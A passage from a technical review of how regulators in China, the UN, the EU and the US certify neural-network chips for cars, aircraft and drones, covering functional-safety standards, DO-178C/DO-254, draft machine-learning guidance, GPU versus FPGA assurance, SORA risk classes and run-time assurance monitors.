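| GB 47955-2026 | Combined driver assistance (Level 2), where the driver supervises the system | 1 January 2027 |
| GB 44721-2026 | Automated driving at Level 3, where a driver must take over on request, and Level 4, where the system needs no driver within set limits | 1 July 2027 |
| GB 39901-2025 | Automatic emergency braking in light vehicles | 1 January 2028 |

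None of the three standards contains a requirement specifically for chips. But as 董 reports, each has a mandatory annex that requires a review of functional-safety documents. The standards also refer to GB/T 34590, China's version of ISO 26262. GB/T 34590 is only a recommended standard, but these references make it binding.

The carmaker sets safety goals for the vehicle, derives requirements for each system from them, and passes requirements on to the components, including chips. The main driving chip, microcontrollers, sensor processors and power-supply chips typically receive levels from ASIL B to D. If a chip maker cannot supply the documents for its part, the carmaker may be unable to complete the review for the whole car.

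Xi argues that vehicle tests cannot replace these documents because the tests cannot reproduce most faults inside a chip. Even if 1,000 test cars drove ten hours a day with the 50-FIT accelerator from the worked example, they would encounter only one missed dangerous fault about every five and a half years. The example also shows why reviewers should look beyond the chip's own documents, since a complete failure analysis is of little use if the customer has removed the watchdog it relies on.

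Novosense, which sells automotive chips, expects the rules to favour companies that have built up safety evidence over many projects. It would benefit from this, but its description of the review is consistent with the one in Validas' *China makes ISO 26262 mandatory for L2 vehicles*. Validas, whose business is helping companies comply, points out that many Level 2 systems outside China have been approved without a formal ISO 26262 programme. UN Regulation 171, the international rule for driver assistance, does not explicitly refer to ISO 26262.

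Functional-safety documents do not show that a network perceives its surroundings well enough, so GB 44721 also requires third-party tests of Level 3 and 4 systems in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. The system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. Chinese standard-setters are working on non-mandatory guidance for the networks themselves. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), they published six drafts on vehicle AI in November, including one on testing end-to-end systems.

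### UN, EU and US rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules are split into two texts under separate treaties. UN Regulation 185 creates a type approval that participating countries mutually recognise. Global Technical Regulation 26 provides a common basis for countries with other systems, including the United States, Canada and China.

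Neither text applies automatically everywhere. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to the participating countries on 30 July. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that Canada has to write the framework into its own regulations before anyone can enforce it there.

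Both texts require an audited safety management system, extensive validation and monitoring after release. They also rule out systems that modify themselves by learning on the road. This restriction could raise questions about analog chips, because recalibrating them changes the deployed network while the car is in service. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. Evidence about the chip would therefore form part of the safety case, and assurance of the chip would depend heavily on how closely the authority examines that evidence.

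Work on the next version has begun. In November, seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed a programme of amendments with final drafts due by January 2029, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

The EU has had an approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It covers vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in automated valet parking, where a car parks itself in a suitable car park. Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* gives the small-series limit as 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment lifted the limit for valet parking in March 2026.

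*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires spot checks of the manufacturer's safety argument. The assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and in the forerunner of ISO 21448, and the manufacturer must make sure its suppliers also manage safety properly. These provisions bring the standards into the approval process, but the manufacturer can choose among several methods of safety analysis.

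The regulation also requires a test of how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any individual unit. The tester sends the signals the unit would produce if it had failed internally. Testing an accelerator this way can show that the car stops safely when the list of detected objects disappears. It cannot show how often the accelerator would output a plausible but wrong list without raising an alarm. The authority depends for that figure on the chip maker's failure analysis and on the carmaker's proof that its assumptions hold.

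In the European Union, Regulation 171 on driver assistance applies only to cars that have such a system. From January 2027, a carmaker that sells the same Level 2 system in Europe and China will need a formal functional-safety file for China that European approval may not have required.

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires them to follow ISO 26262. The federal safety standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the core of the new global regulation, but American carmakers would have to submit one only if the United States adopted such a rule. Until then, investigators and courts are most likely to examine the chip's safety documents after a crash.

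## Aviation and drone certification

Aviation authorities examine a vehicle's computers more closely than road authorities do. Before they approve an aircraft, they review how its makers developed the software and chips, based on evidence the applicant must provide. The rules for this review were developed for programs and circuits that engineers design by hand, and they fit neural networks poorly. Most small drones are not subject to these rules.

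### Separate standards for software and hardware

A safety analysis first gives each aircraft function a DAL, from E to A. Two standards then cover how companies develop the parts that carry out the function. DO-178C, from 2011, applies to software and has 71 objectives at DAL A but 26 at DAL D. DO-254, from 2000, applies to electronic hardware. Neither is a law, but authorities accept both as ways of complying with the law. An applicant who prefers another method has to convince the authority that it works equally well.

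DO-254 is older than most modern accelerators, so in 2020 EASA published AMC 20-152A, which explains how to apply the standard to current chips. It distinguishes custom devices from commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) devices. A custom device is an ASIC or FPGA whose logic the applicant or its supplier designs, and the applicant has to show that the logic meets its requirements. For a COTS device, whose maker won't share the design with buyers, the applicant has to show that it understands the chip well enough, knows its published defects and uses it within its limits.

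Both standards rely on tracing. Suppose one requirement is that the crew must get a warning if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. A reviewer can follow this requirement to a more detailed one, and from there to the line of code or the comparator circuit that checks for 500 feet. The reviewer can also start from a line of code and check which requirement it serves, because code that serves no requirement may do something nobody wanted.

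A network that detects other aircraft has requirements too, such as finding a light aircraft at a distance of 2 kilometres. But nobody can say which requirement a weight of 0.30 in the twelfth layer serves, because it contributes a little to the detection of aeroplanes, balloons and birds alike. Tracing the lines of code doesn't help either, because they only multiply and add, whatever the network has learned. Cofer (2023), of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, goes further and calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for such models.

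A standard check on software tests also doesn't work for neural networks. Testers record which parts of the code their tests have run, and any unrun part points to a missing test or requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a network, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A photo of an empty sky would therefore give full coverage without showing whether the network will miss an aircraft.

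DAL D is the natural place to start because these difficulties are smaller there. At that level, DO-178C doesn't require a trace down to the source code or a coverage measurement, and applicants don't have to follow AMC 20-152A.

### Software, data or hardware?

Which standard applies to a network depends on how engineers put it into the chip. For example, they could build the same detector, with integer weights, in three ways.

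In the first design, an accelerator loads the weights from memory. The accelerator is hardware and its driver is software, but the weights are neither circuits nor instructions. DO-178C has a category for this, the parameter data item, a file of values that changes what a program does without changing its code. Airlines use such files to adapt a program to a particular aircraft. But developers may verify the file separately from the program only if, among other conditions, they can verify all the behaviour its contents can cause. They can do this for a dozen settings but not for 26 million weights, so classifying the weights as data doesn't remove the problem.

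An engineer could instead compile the network into FPGA logic, so that a weight of 13 becomes a multiplier that always multiplies by 13. The weight is then part of a circuit description, and DO-254 applies to it. This doesn't make it any easier to show which requirement calls for 13 rather than 12. The program that generated the circuit description also becomes a design tool, so the applicant has to check its output or justify trusting it.

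If a neural network's weights are fixed in an ASIC during manufacture, the network may contain no software. DO-178C would then not apply to it, and the learned function would fall entirely under a hardware standard that was not written with training data in mind.

| | Weights loaded into an accelerator | Network compiled into FPGA logic | Network fixed in an ASIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the weights are** | Data that the chip reads | Part of a circuit description | Part of the silicon |
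| **Main standard for them** | DO-178C | DO-254 | DO-254 |
| **Standard for the multipliers** | DO-254, with the COTS objectives if the chip is bought in | DO-254 | DO-254 |
| **What no standard in the table covers** | Training data and learning | Training data and learning | Training data and learning |

All three chips could compute the same function bit for bit, in which case they would fail to detect the same aircraft. It therefore makes little sense for the evidence about the learning to depend on where the weights are stored. The evidence about the circuits does have to differ between chips, because a wiring error in the FPGA design and an undocumented defect in a purchased accelerator need different checks.

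### The draft standard for machine learning

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on this gap since 2019. Its standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the American aviation authority, describes draft 7 from August 2025. The first edition covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control. It is limited to supervised learning, in which developers train the network on labelled examples, and the network must not keep learning in service. The edition cannot be used for functions above DAL C.

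The draft's main unit is the machine-learning constituent, a set of one or more models together with the processing of their input and output data. Developers can implement it in software, hardware or both. They first set requirements for the constituent, manage the training data, and train and verify the model. They then hand the model over to the software and hardware teams, who follow the existing standards, DO-178C and DO-254. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to put the software and hardware parts together before they can verify that the implementation still matches the trained model.

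This arrangement answers most of the question about the three chips, because the same learning evidence serves all of them. But two statements in the presentation fit it poorly. The first is that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The second is that supporting hardware, such as sensors, graphics processors and memory, counts as random hardware. The first statement is wrong for the ASIC with fixed weights, because its model has become a pattern of transistors, which is not software in the ordinary sense.

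There is still a reasonable case for this treatment. After training, the model is a fixed list of operations, so its errors, like software errors, should not be described by a failure rate per hour. Physical failures of the chip do have a rate, which rises sharply at airliner altitudes, and the existing safety analysis handles such rates. Leaving the hardware to DO-254 also means the committee doesn't have to write a second set of rules for the same chips.

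Accelerators can have design errors as well as random faults. Suppose an accelerator adds pairs of 8-bit products in a 16-bit register. The product of −128 and −128 is 16,384, and two such products add up to 32,768, one more than the register can hold. If the designers forgot to limit the sum, it wraps around to −32,768. This is a systematic fault, so neither a FIT figure nor a second identical chip would reveal it.

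DO-254 should catch this error in a custom chip if the applicant still applies it in full. In a COTS accelerator, the applicant can't see the register and can rely only on the maker's list of defects and its own tests. The treatment is therefore a sound way to divide the work, but it doesn't describe the hardware accurately. The final text would be safer if it stated that "random" refers to one class of chip failure and that DO-254 and tests of the finished constituent must still cover design errors.

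The draft standard can still change. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

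### How long an inference can take

A correct answer that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Worst-case execution time is the longest that a program can take on its hardware, over all inputs and all starting conditions. Even a million test runs don't establish it, because the next run may be slower. Engineers need to know in detail how the chip works to calculate a true upper limit.

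Neural networks have an advantage here because most of them perform the same number of operations on every image. The convolutional layer described at the start, which has 1.47 billion multiply-and-add steps, takes 360,000 clock ticks on an accelerator with 4,096 multipliers. At 500 MHz that is 0.72 milliseconds, as long as the weights and inputs arrive on time.

A neural network's results may arrive late if other programs use the same memory. Suppose the network's program calculates for 5 milliseconds and reads from memory 100,000 times, at 100 nanoseconds per read. Alone on the chip, it finishes in 15 milliseconds. If three other cores also use the memory, each read may have to wait for one read from each of them, which raises its time to 400 nanoseconds. The program then takes 45 milliseconds, and a camera that takes 30 images a second has already delivered the next one. This delay can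 happen when nothing is broken, and the programs on the other cores may have nothing to do with the network.

EASA's AMC 20-193, published in 2022, covers interference between the active cores of a processor, which can slow each other down through shared memory, caches and buses. The applicant has to identify these channels and either close them or limit their effect. If the platform guarantees each program its own share of time and memory, developers can verify the programs separately. Otherwise they have to measure timing with all the software running together, and changing one program may mean re-examining the timing evidence for the others.

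For years many makers avoided the problem by switching off all cores but one. ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024) reports that Collins announced the first FAA approval of a fully enabled multi-core processor that year. The approval allows a cockpit display to use all cores at once, at every DAL, and Collins puts the gain over single-core processors at 75%. This shows that applicants can solve the problem for a few CPU cores, but a GPU has thousands of cores.

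### One developer's case for FPGAs over GPUs

Daedalean, a Swiss company, needed 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each camera, more than an ordinary flight computer can deliver. It chose FPGAs and explained why it rejected GPUs in an appendix to the study by Cima and colleagues. The study's first edition omitted the appendix as confidential, and Cima and colleagues added it in January 2024. The appendix gives the developer's own view, written in 2021 after it had already chosen FPGAs, and EASA has not adopted it as a finding.

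Most of the argument follows the objectives for COTS devices in AMC 20-152A:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do | Daedalean's difficulty with GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| COTS-2 | Obtain manuals, data sheets and notices of changes; at DAL A and B, also consider whether the device is mature | Makers replace designs after a few years and treat the manuals as trade secrets |
| COTS-3 | Show that the device is reliable if it runs outside the maker's limits | Consumer chips may fail in extreme heat or cold, and they change their own voltage and speed |
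| COTS-4 | Propose how to assure microcode that the maker has not qualified | One AMD chip needs about 650 kilobytes of secret microcode |
| COTS-5 | Assess the list of known defects | Buyers of high-end GPUs can rarely get one |
| COTS-7 | Verify the intended use, including the interface to the software; at DAL A and B, also show that unused functions do no harm | No maker of a powerful enough device would supply the information, even under a confidentiality agreement |

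Microcode is a set of small built-in programs that run parts of the chip, in this case including power management and scheduling. It can therefore affect how the chip reacts to heat, so a buyer who cannot read the microcode cannot predict that reaction. Daedalean tried to work from an open-source driver and reverse-engineered part of it, but could not get the information needed to finish.

Two GPUs of the same model can also differ in timing. A large chip often has a few defective areas, so makers disable some regions before selling the chip. Data has to travel around the disabled regions, which are in different places on different chips. A worst-case time measured on one chip may therefore be too short for another.

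The appendix is less one-sided about interference. A GPU assigns work to cores as it runs, whereas AMC 20-193 is written for programs that stay on the core they started on. But a network repeats a small number of routines, and the cores in a group carry them out nearly in step. Developers can also choose the routines before the flight instead of letting the software search for the fastest. Daedalean concludes that meeting AMC 20-193 with a GPU is hard but not infeasible. It is more worried that a GPU can read and write main memory by itself, which can slow down the CPU, and that there is no documented way to limit this access.

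The case is strong on documentation but proves less than it seems to. Two of the demands, on maturity and on unused functions, apply only at DAL A and B, and no authority currently accepts a neural network at those levels. The appendix also doesn't check FPGAs against the same demands. An engineer who writes the whole circuit for an FPGA can document every register, but one who loads a ready-made accelerator from the FPGA's vendor may face the same secrecy. The researchers who studied AMD's accelerator, for example, had to work out where it sits in the configuration memory. FPGAs also have their own weakness, since a flipped configuration bit changes the circuit.

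*Navigating Airworthiness Concerns with Deploying AI/ML Applications*, a survey from outside Daedalean, also recommends FPGAs as one way to reduce the problems of multi-core processors, which it describes as worse in GPUs.

The most concrete replies are products. In 2022 the Khronos Group, an industry body that maintains programming interfaces for GPUs, released Vulkan SC for safety-critical systems. Developers compile their GPU programs before the flight and reserve memory in advance, which removes two sources of unpredictable timing. The company CoreAVI sells drivers for selected AMD and Arm GPUs together with evidence for certification. These products cover much of the software around the GPU. For the microcode and the hardware scheduler, applicants still depend on what the chip's maker will disclose, so Daedalean's central complaint still partly holds.

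### What EASA asks for

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to a human:

| Level | Role of the AI | Aviation example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions | Sorting recorded data |
| 1 | Assists a human | Pointing out other aircraft to the pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Flying an approach while the pilot supervises |
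| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A delivery drone that chooses its own path |

The levels come from an EASA paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), and the examples are illustrations. The levels are separate from the DALs, which rank how bad a failure would be.

EASA has published its expectations in a series of concept papers. These are guidance for early applicants, and EASA turns them into binding conditions case by case. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline with labelled examples, and none in parts at DAL A or B. A network does not get a lower DAL just because it is a small part of a larger system.

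Several objectives directly concern chips. The applicant has to document every transformation between the training computer and the aircraft and show that none of them degrades the model's behaviour. If the chip or the development tools change later, an impact analysis has to determine which objectives to reopen. Another objective requires a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. The papers do not list accepted methods. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for achieving EASA's objectives.

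In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for formal rules on AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* summarises the scope as Levels 1 and 2, with supervised and unsupervised learning. The proposal sets out a general framework, which a second proposal is to adapt to individual areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

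A drone that flies without a pilot's supervision is a Level 3 system, so the first proposal does not cover it. EASA (2026) addressed Level 3 in June, in a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which also adds reinforcement learning. The comment period ended in August. In Europe, the rules for the network itself are therefore at least one step behind for an autonomous drone compared with a cockpit assistant.

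### What the FAA asks for

The FAA starts with individual projects rather than general rules. Its principles include using existing regulation as much as possible, proceeding incrementally, and distinguishing "learned" AI, which is fixed before flight, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing (FAA, 2024). The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". This is compatible with using existing regulation, because the FAA keeps its approval process and safety requirements but expects new kinds of evidence where DO-178C provides none. In March 2024, the FAA (2024) gave training data sets and the learning process as examples of what traditional software assurance does not cover.

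The applicant and the authority agree on the new evidence in an issue paper, which records how one project will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has doubts about ED-324 because the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished product. The FAA would prefer applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed model and then prove that the model meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, the statistical confidence in its outputs, and whether the data covers all valid inputs.

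The FAA's position has merit for networks built into chips. Testing the final hardware might reveal the 16-bit register that wraps around, which even perfect documentation of the training process would not. But sample size limits what measurements can show, so they work best for functions where an occasional error is tolerable. At higher levels, an applicant would also need evidence about the process.

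The FAA is also funding research into a more general route, the Overarching Properties. Paul, Prince and colleagues apply them to a system that uses AI to line an aircraft up with the runway. An applicant who takes this route argues that the specified behaviour is what the users need, that the product behaves as specified, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. None of these properties is specific to software or hardware, so they would suit a network implemented in either. The third is the hardest to show for a trained network, because nobody can list everything it does beyond its specification.

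### Has anyone approved an airborne network?

The best-documented case is a small network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose it as a trial because it is only DAL D and the pilot can ignore the advice. The old algorithm presumably also made testing easier, because it can supply the right answer for any number of inputs. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show compliance, and an approved issue paper records the agreement, but the approval covers only the method, not a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, stress that the network still had to meet the usual level of assurance.

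In Europe, EASA's AI programme manager thought a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. The system does not seem to have been approved yet.

The FAA's approval of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a poor precedent for approving a neural network, because ACAS X looks up its advice in large tables that a computer optimised in advance, and engineers can inspect those tables entry by entry. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, calls it an AI system that the FAA approved years ago, because its designers derived its logic with machine-learning techniques. Researchers later trained neural networks to imitate such tables in less memory, and those are the ACAS Xu networks that appear in so many verification studies.

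### Why most small drones never meet these rules

A camera drone that uses a network to dodge trees can go on sale in Europe without anyone having applied DO-178C or DO-254 to it. EU drone rules depend on the risk of the flight and distinguish three categories:

| Category | Typical flight | What the authorities require |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Under 25 kg, within the pilot's sight, no higher than 120 metres | No permission for the flight; new drones carry a class label for basic product requirements |
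| Specific | Delivery or inspection beyond the pilot's sight | Usually an authorisation from the national authority, based on a risk assessment |
| Certified | Carrying passengers, or flying a large drone over crowds | Certification of the drone and its operator, much as for crewed aircraft |

In the open category, safety depends mainly on the pilot, who is expected to notice if the vision chip fails. A drone may follow a programmed route or avoid obstacles by itself, but the pilot must be able to take over, and EASA does not allow fully autonomous flight in this category.

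Autonomous delivery drones usually fall into the specific category. Their operators typically use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from an international group of aviation authorities. In version 2.5, the operator first determines a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. A drone up to 1 metre across that flies no faster than 25 metres per second starts at class 5 over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. If most of these people are indoors, the class can fall to 4. The operator then determines an air risk class, from a to d, for the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Together the two classes give a level from I to VI, known as the SAIL:

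| Flight with the same drone | Ground risk | Air risk | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 4 | c | IV |
| Suburb where the operator can show that few aircraft fly | 4 | b | III |
| Farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre | 3 | b | II |

The level determines how much evidence the operator needs. SORA's objective on the drone's system safety and reliability starts to apply at level III. At level IV, EASA reviews the drone's design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate. The demands on software and electronics begin to resemble those for aircraft only near the top of the scale.

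The drone in the table has the same chip and the same network on all three flights. SORA limits the harm that a failure could do, mainly by keeping the drone away from people, and requires little evidence about how likely the network is to fail. This is sensible for a light drone over fields, because full DO-178C and DO-254 evidence could cost more than developing the drone. The approach is weaker when thousands of drones with the same network fly over the same suburbs, because they all share its systematic faults, while each authorisation covers only one operator's flights.

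In the United States, drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) normally fly under Part 107 of the aviation rules. The pilot must keep the drone in sight and check it before the flight, and the drone needs no airworthiness certificate. Operators who want to fly beyond the pilot's sight need a waiver, exemption or other approval. The FAA has issued type certificates for some delivery drones based on durability and reliability tests, in which the drone must fly for many hours without a serious failure. Matternet's M2 was the first to pass, in 2022.

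Flight tests have the advantage of checking the network, the chip and the rest of the drone together, but they provide only modest statistical evidence of reliability. If a drone flies 1,000 hours without a failure, its maker can be 95% confident only that failures occur less than once in about 330 hours. The tests also cover only the places and weather in which the drone flew.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 to allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg). A manufacturer would declare that its drone meets FAA-accepted industry standards instead of applying for a type certificate. How closely anyone examines the chip would then depend on those standards.

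### Run-time assurance

One industry standard offers a way to use a network that nobody can fully verify. ASTM F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM International, describes run-time assurance, in which a simple, trustworthy monitor supervises a complex function and takes control away from it when necessary. The arrangement has four main parts:

- the complex function, such as a network that steers the drone
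- a monitor that checks whether the drone is about to leave its safe limits
- a recovery function, such as braking and hovering
- a switch that hands control to the recovery function

Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the monitor and the switch take up to half a second, the drone covers up to another 7.5 metres first. The monitor therefore has to act when the edge is 30 metres away. It needs only the drone's position and speed for this calculation, and engineers can develop it under DO-178C in the ordinary way.

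An independent monitor stops the drone at the edge of its area whether the error came from a weak network, a faulty conversion or a hardware fault in the accelerator. This fits well with SORA, whose stricter requirements for keeping a drone inside its area call for a recognised development standard for software and electronics in which an error could directly send the drone outside. With the monitor in place, an error in the network alone cannot do that.

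The monitor needs its own chip and its own source of position data to be independent. Engineers also have to set its limits carefully, because a monitor that intervenes too early interrupts safe flights and may leave a drone hovering in another drone's path.

It is less clear whether a monitor allows the network itself to have a lower DAL. ASTM F3269 is based on the idea that the safety argument depends on the trusted parts. EASA refuses to lower a network's level just because the network belongs to a larger system, but that doesn't rule out lowering it because a monitor can override the network, which is a much better reason. An applicant would still have to persuade the authority in each case.

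Like the ASIL D monitors in cars, a run-time monitor is better at checking simple limits, such as height, speed and distance from a boundary, than at checking perception. It cannot easily check whether a child is standing in the garden where a delivery drone is descending. Wing's drones avoid part of this problem by hovering several metres up and lowering the parcel on a line, which keeps the drone out of reach even if its network has failed to detect someone.
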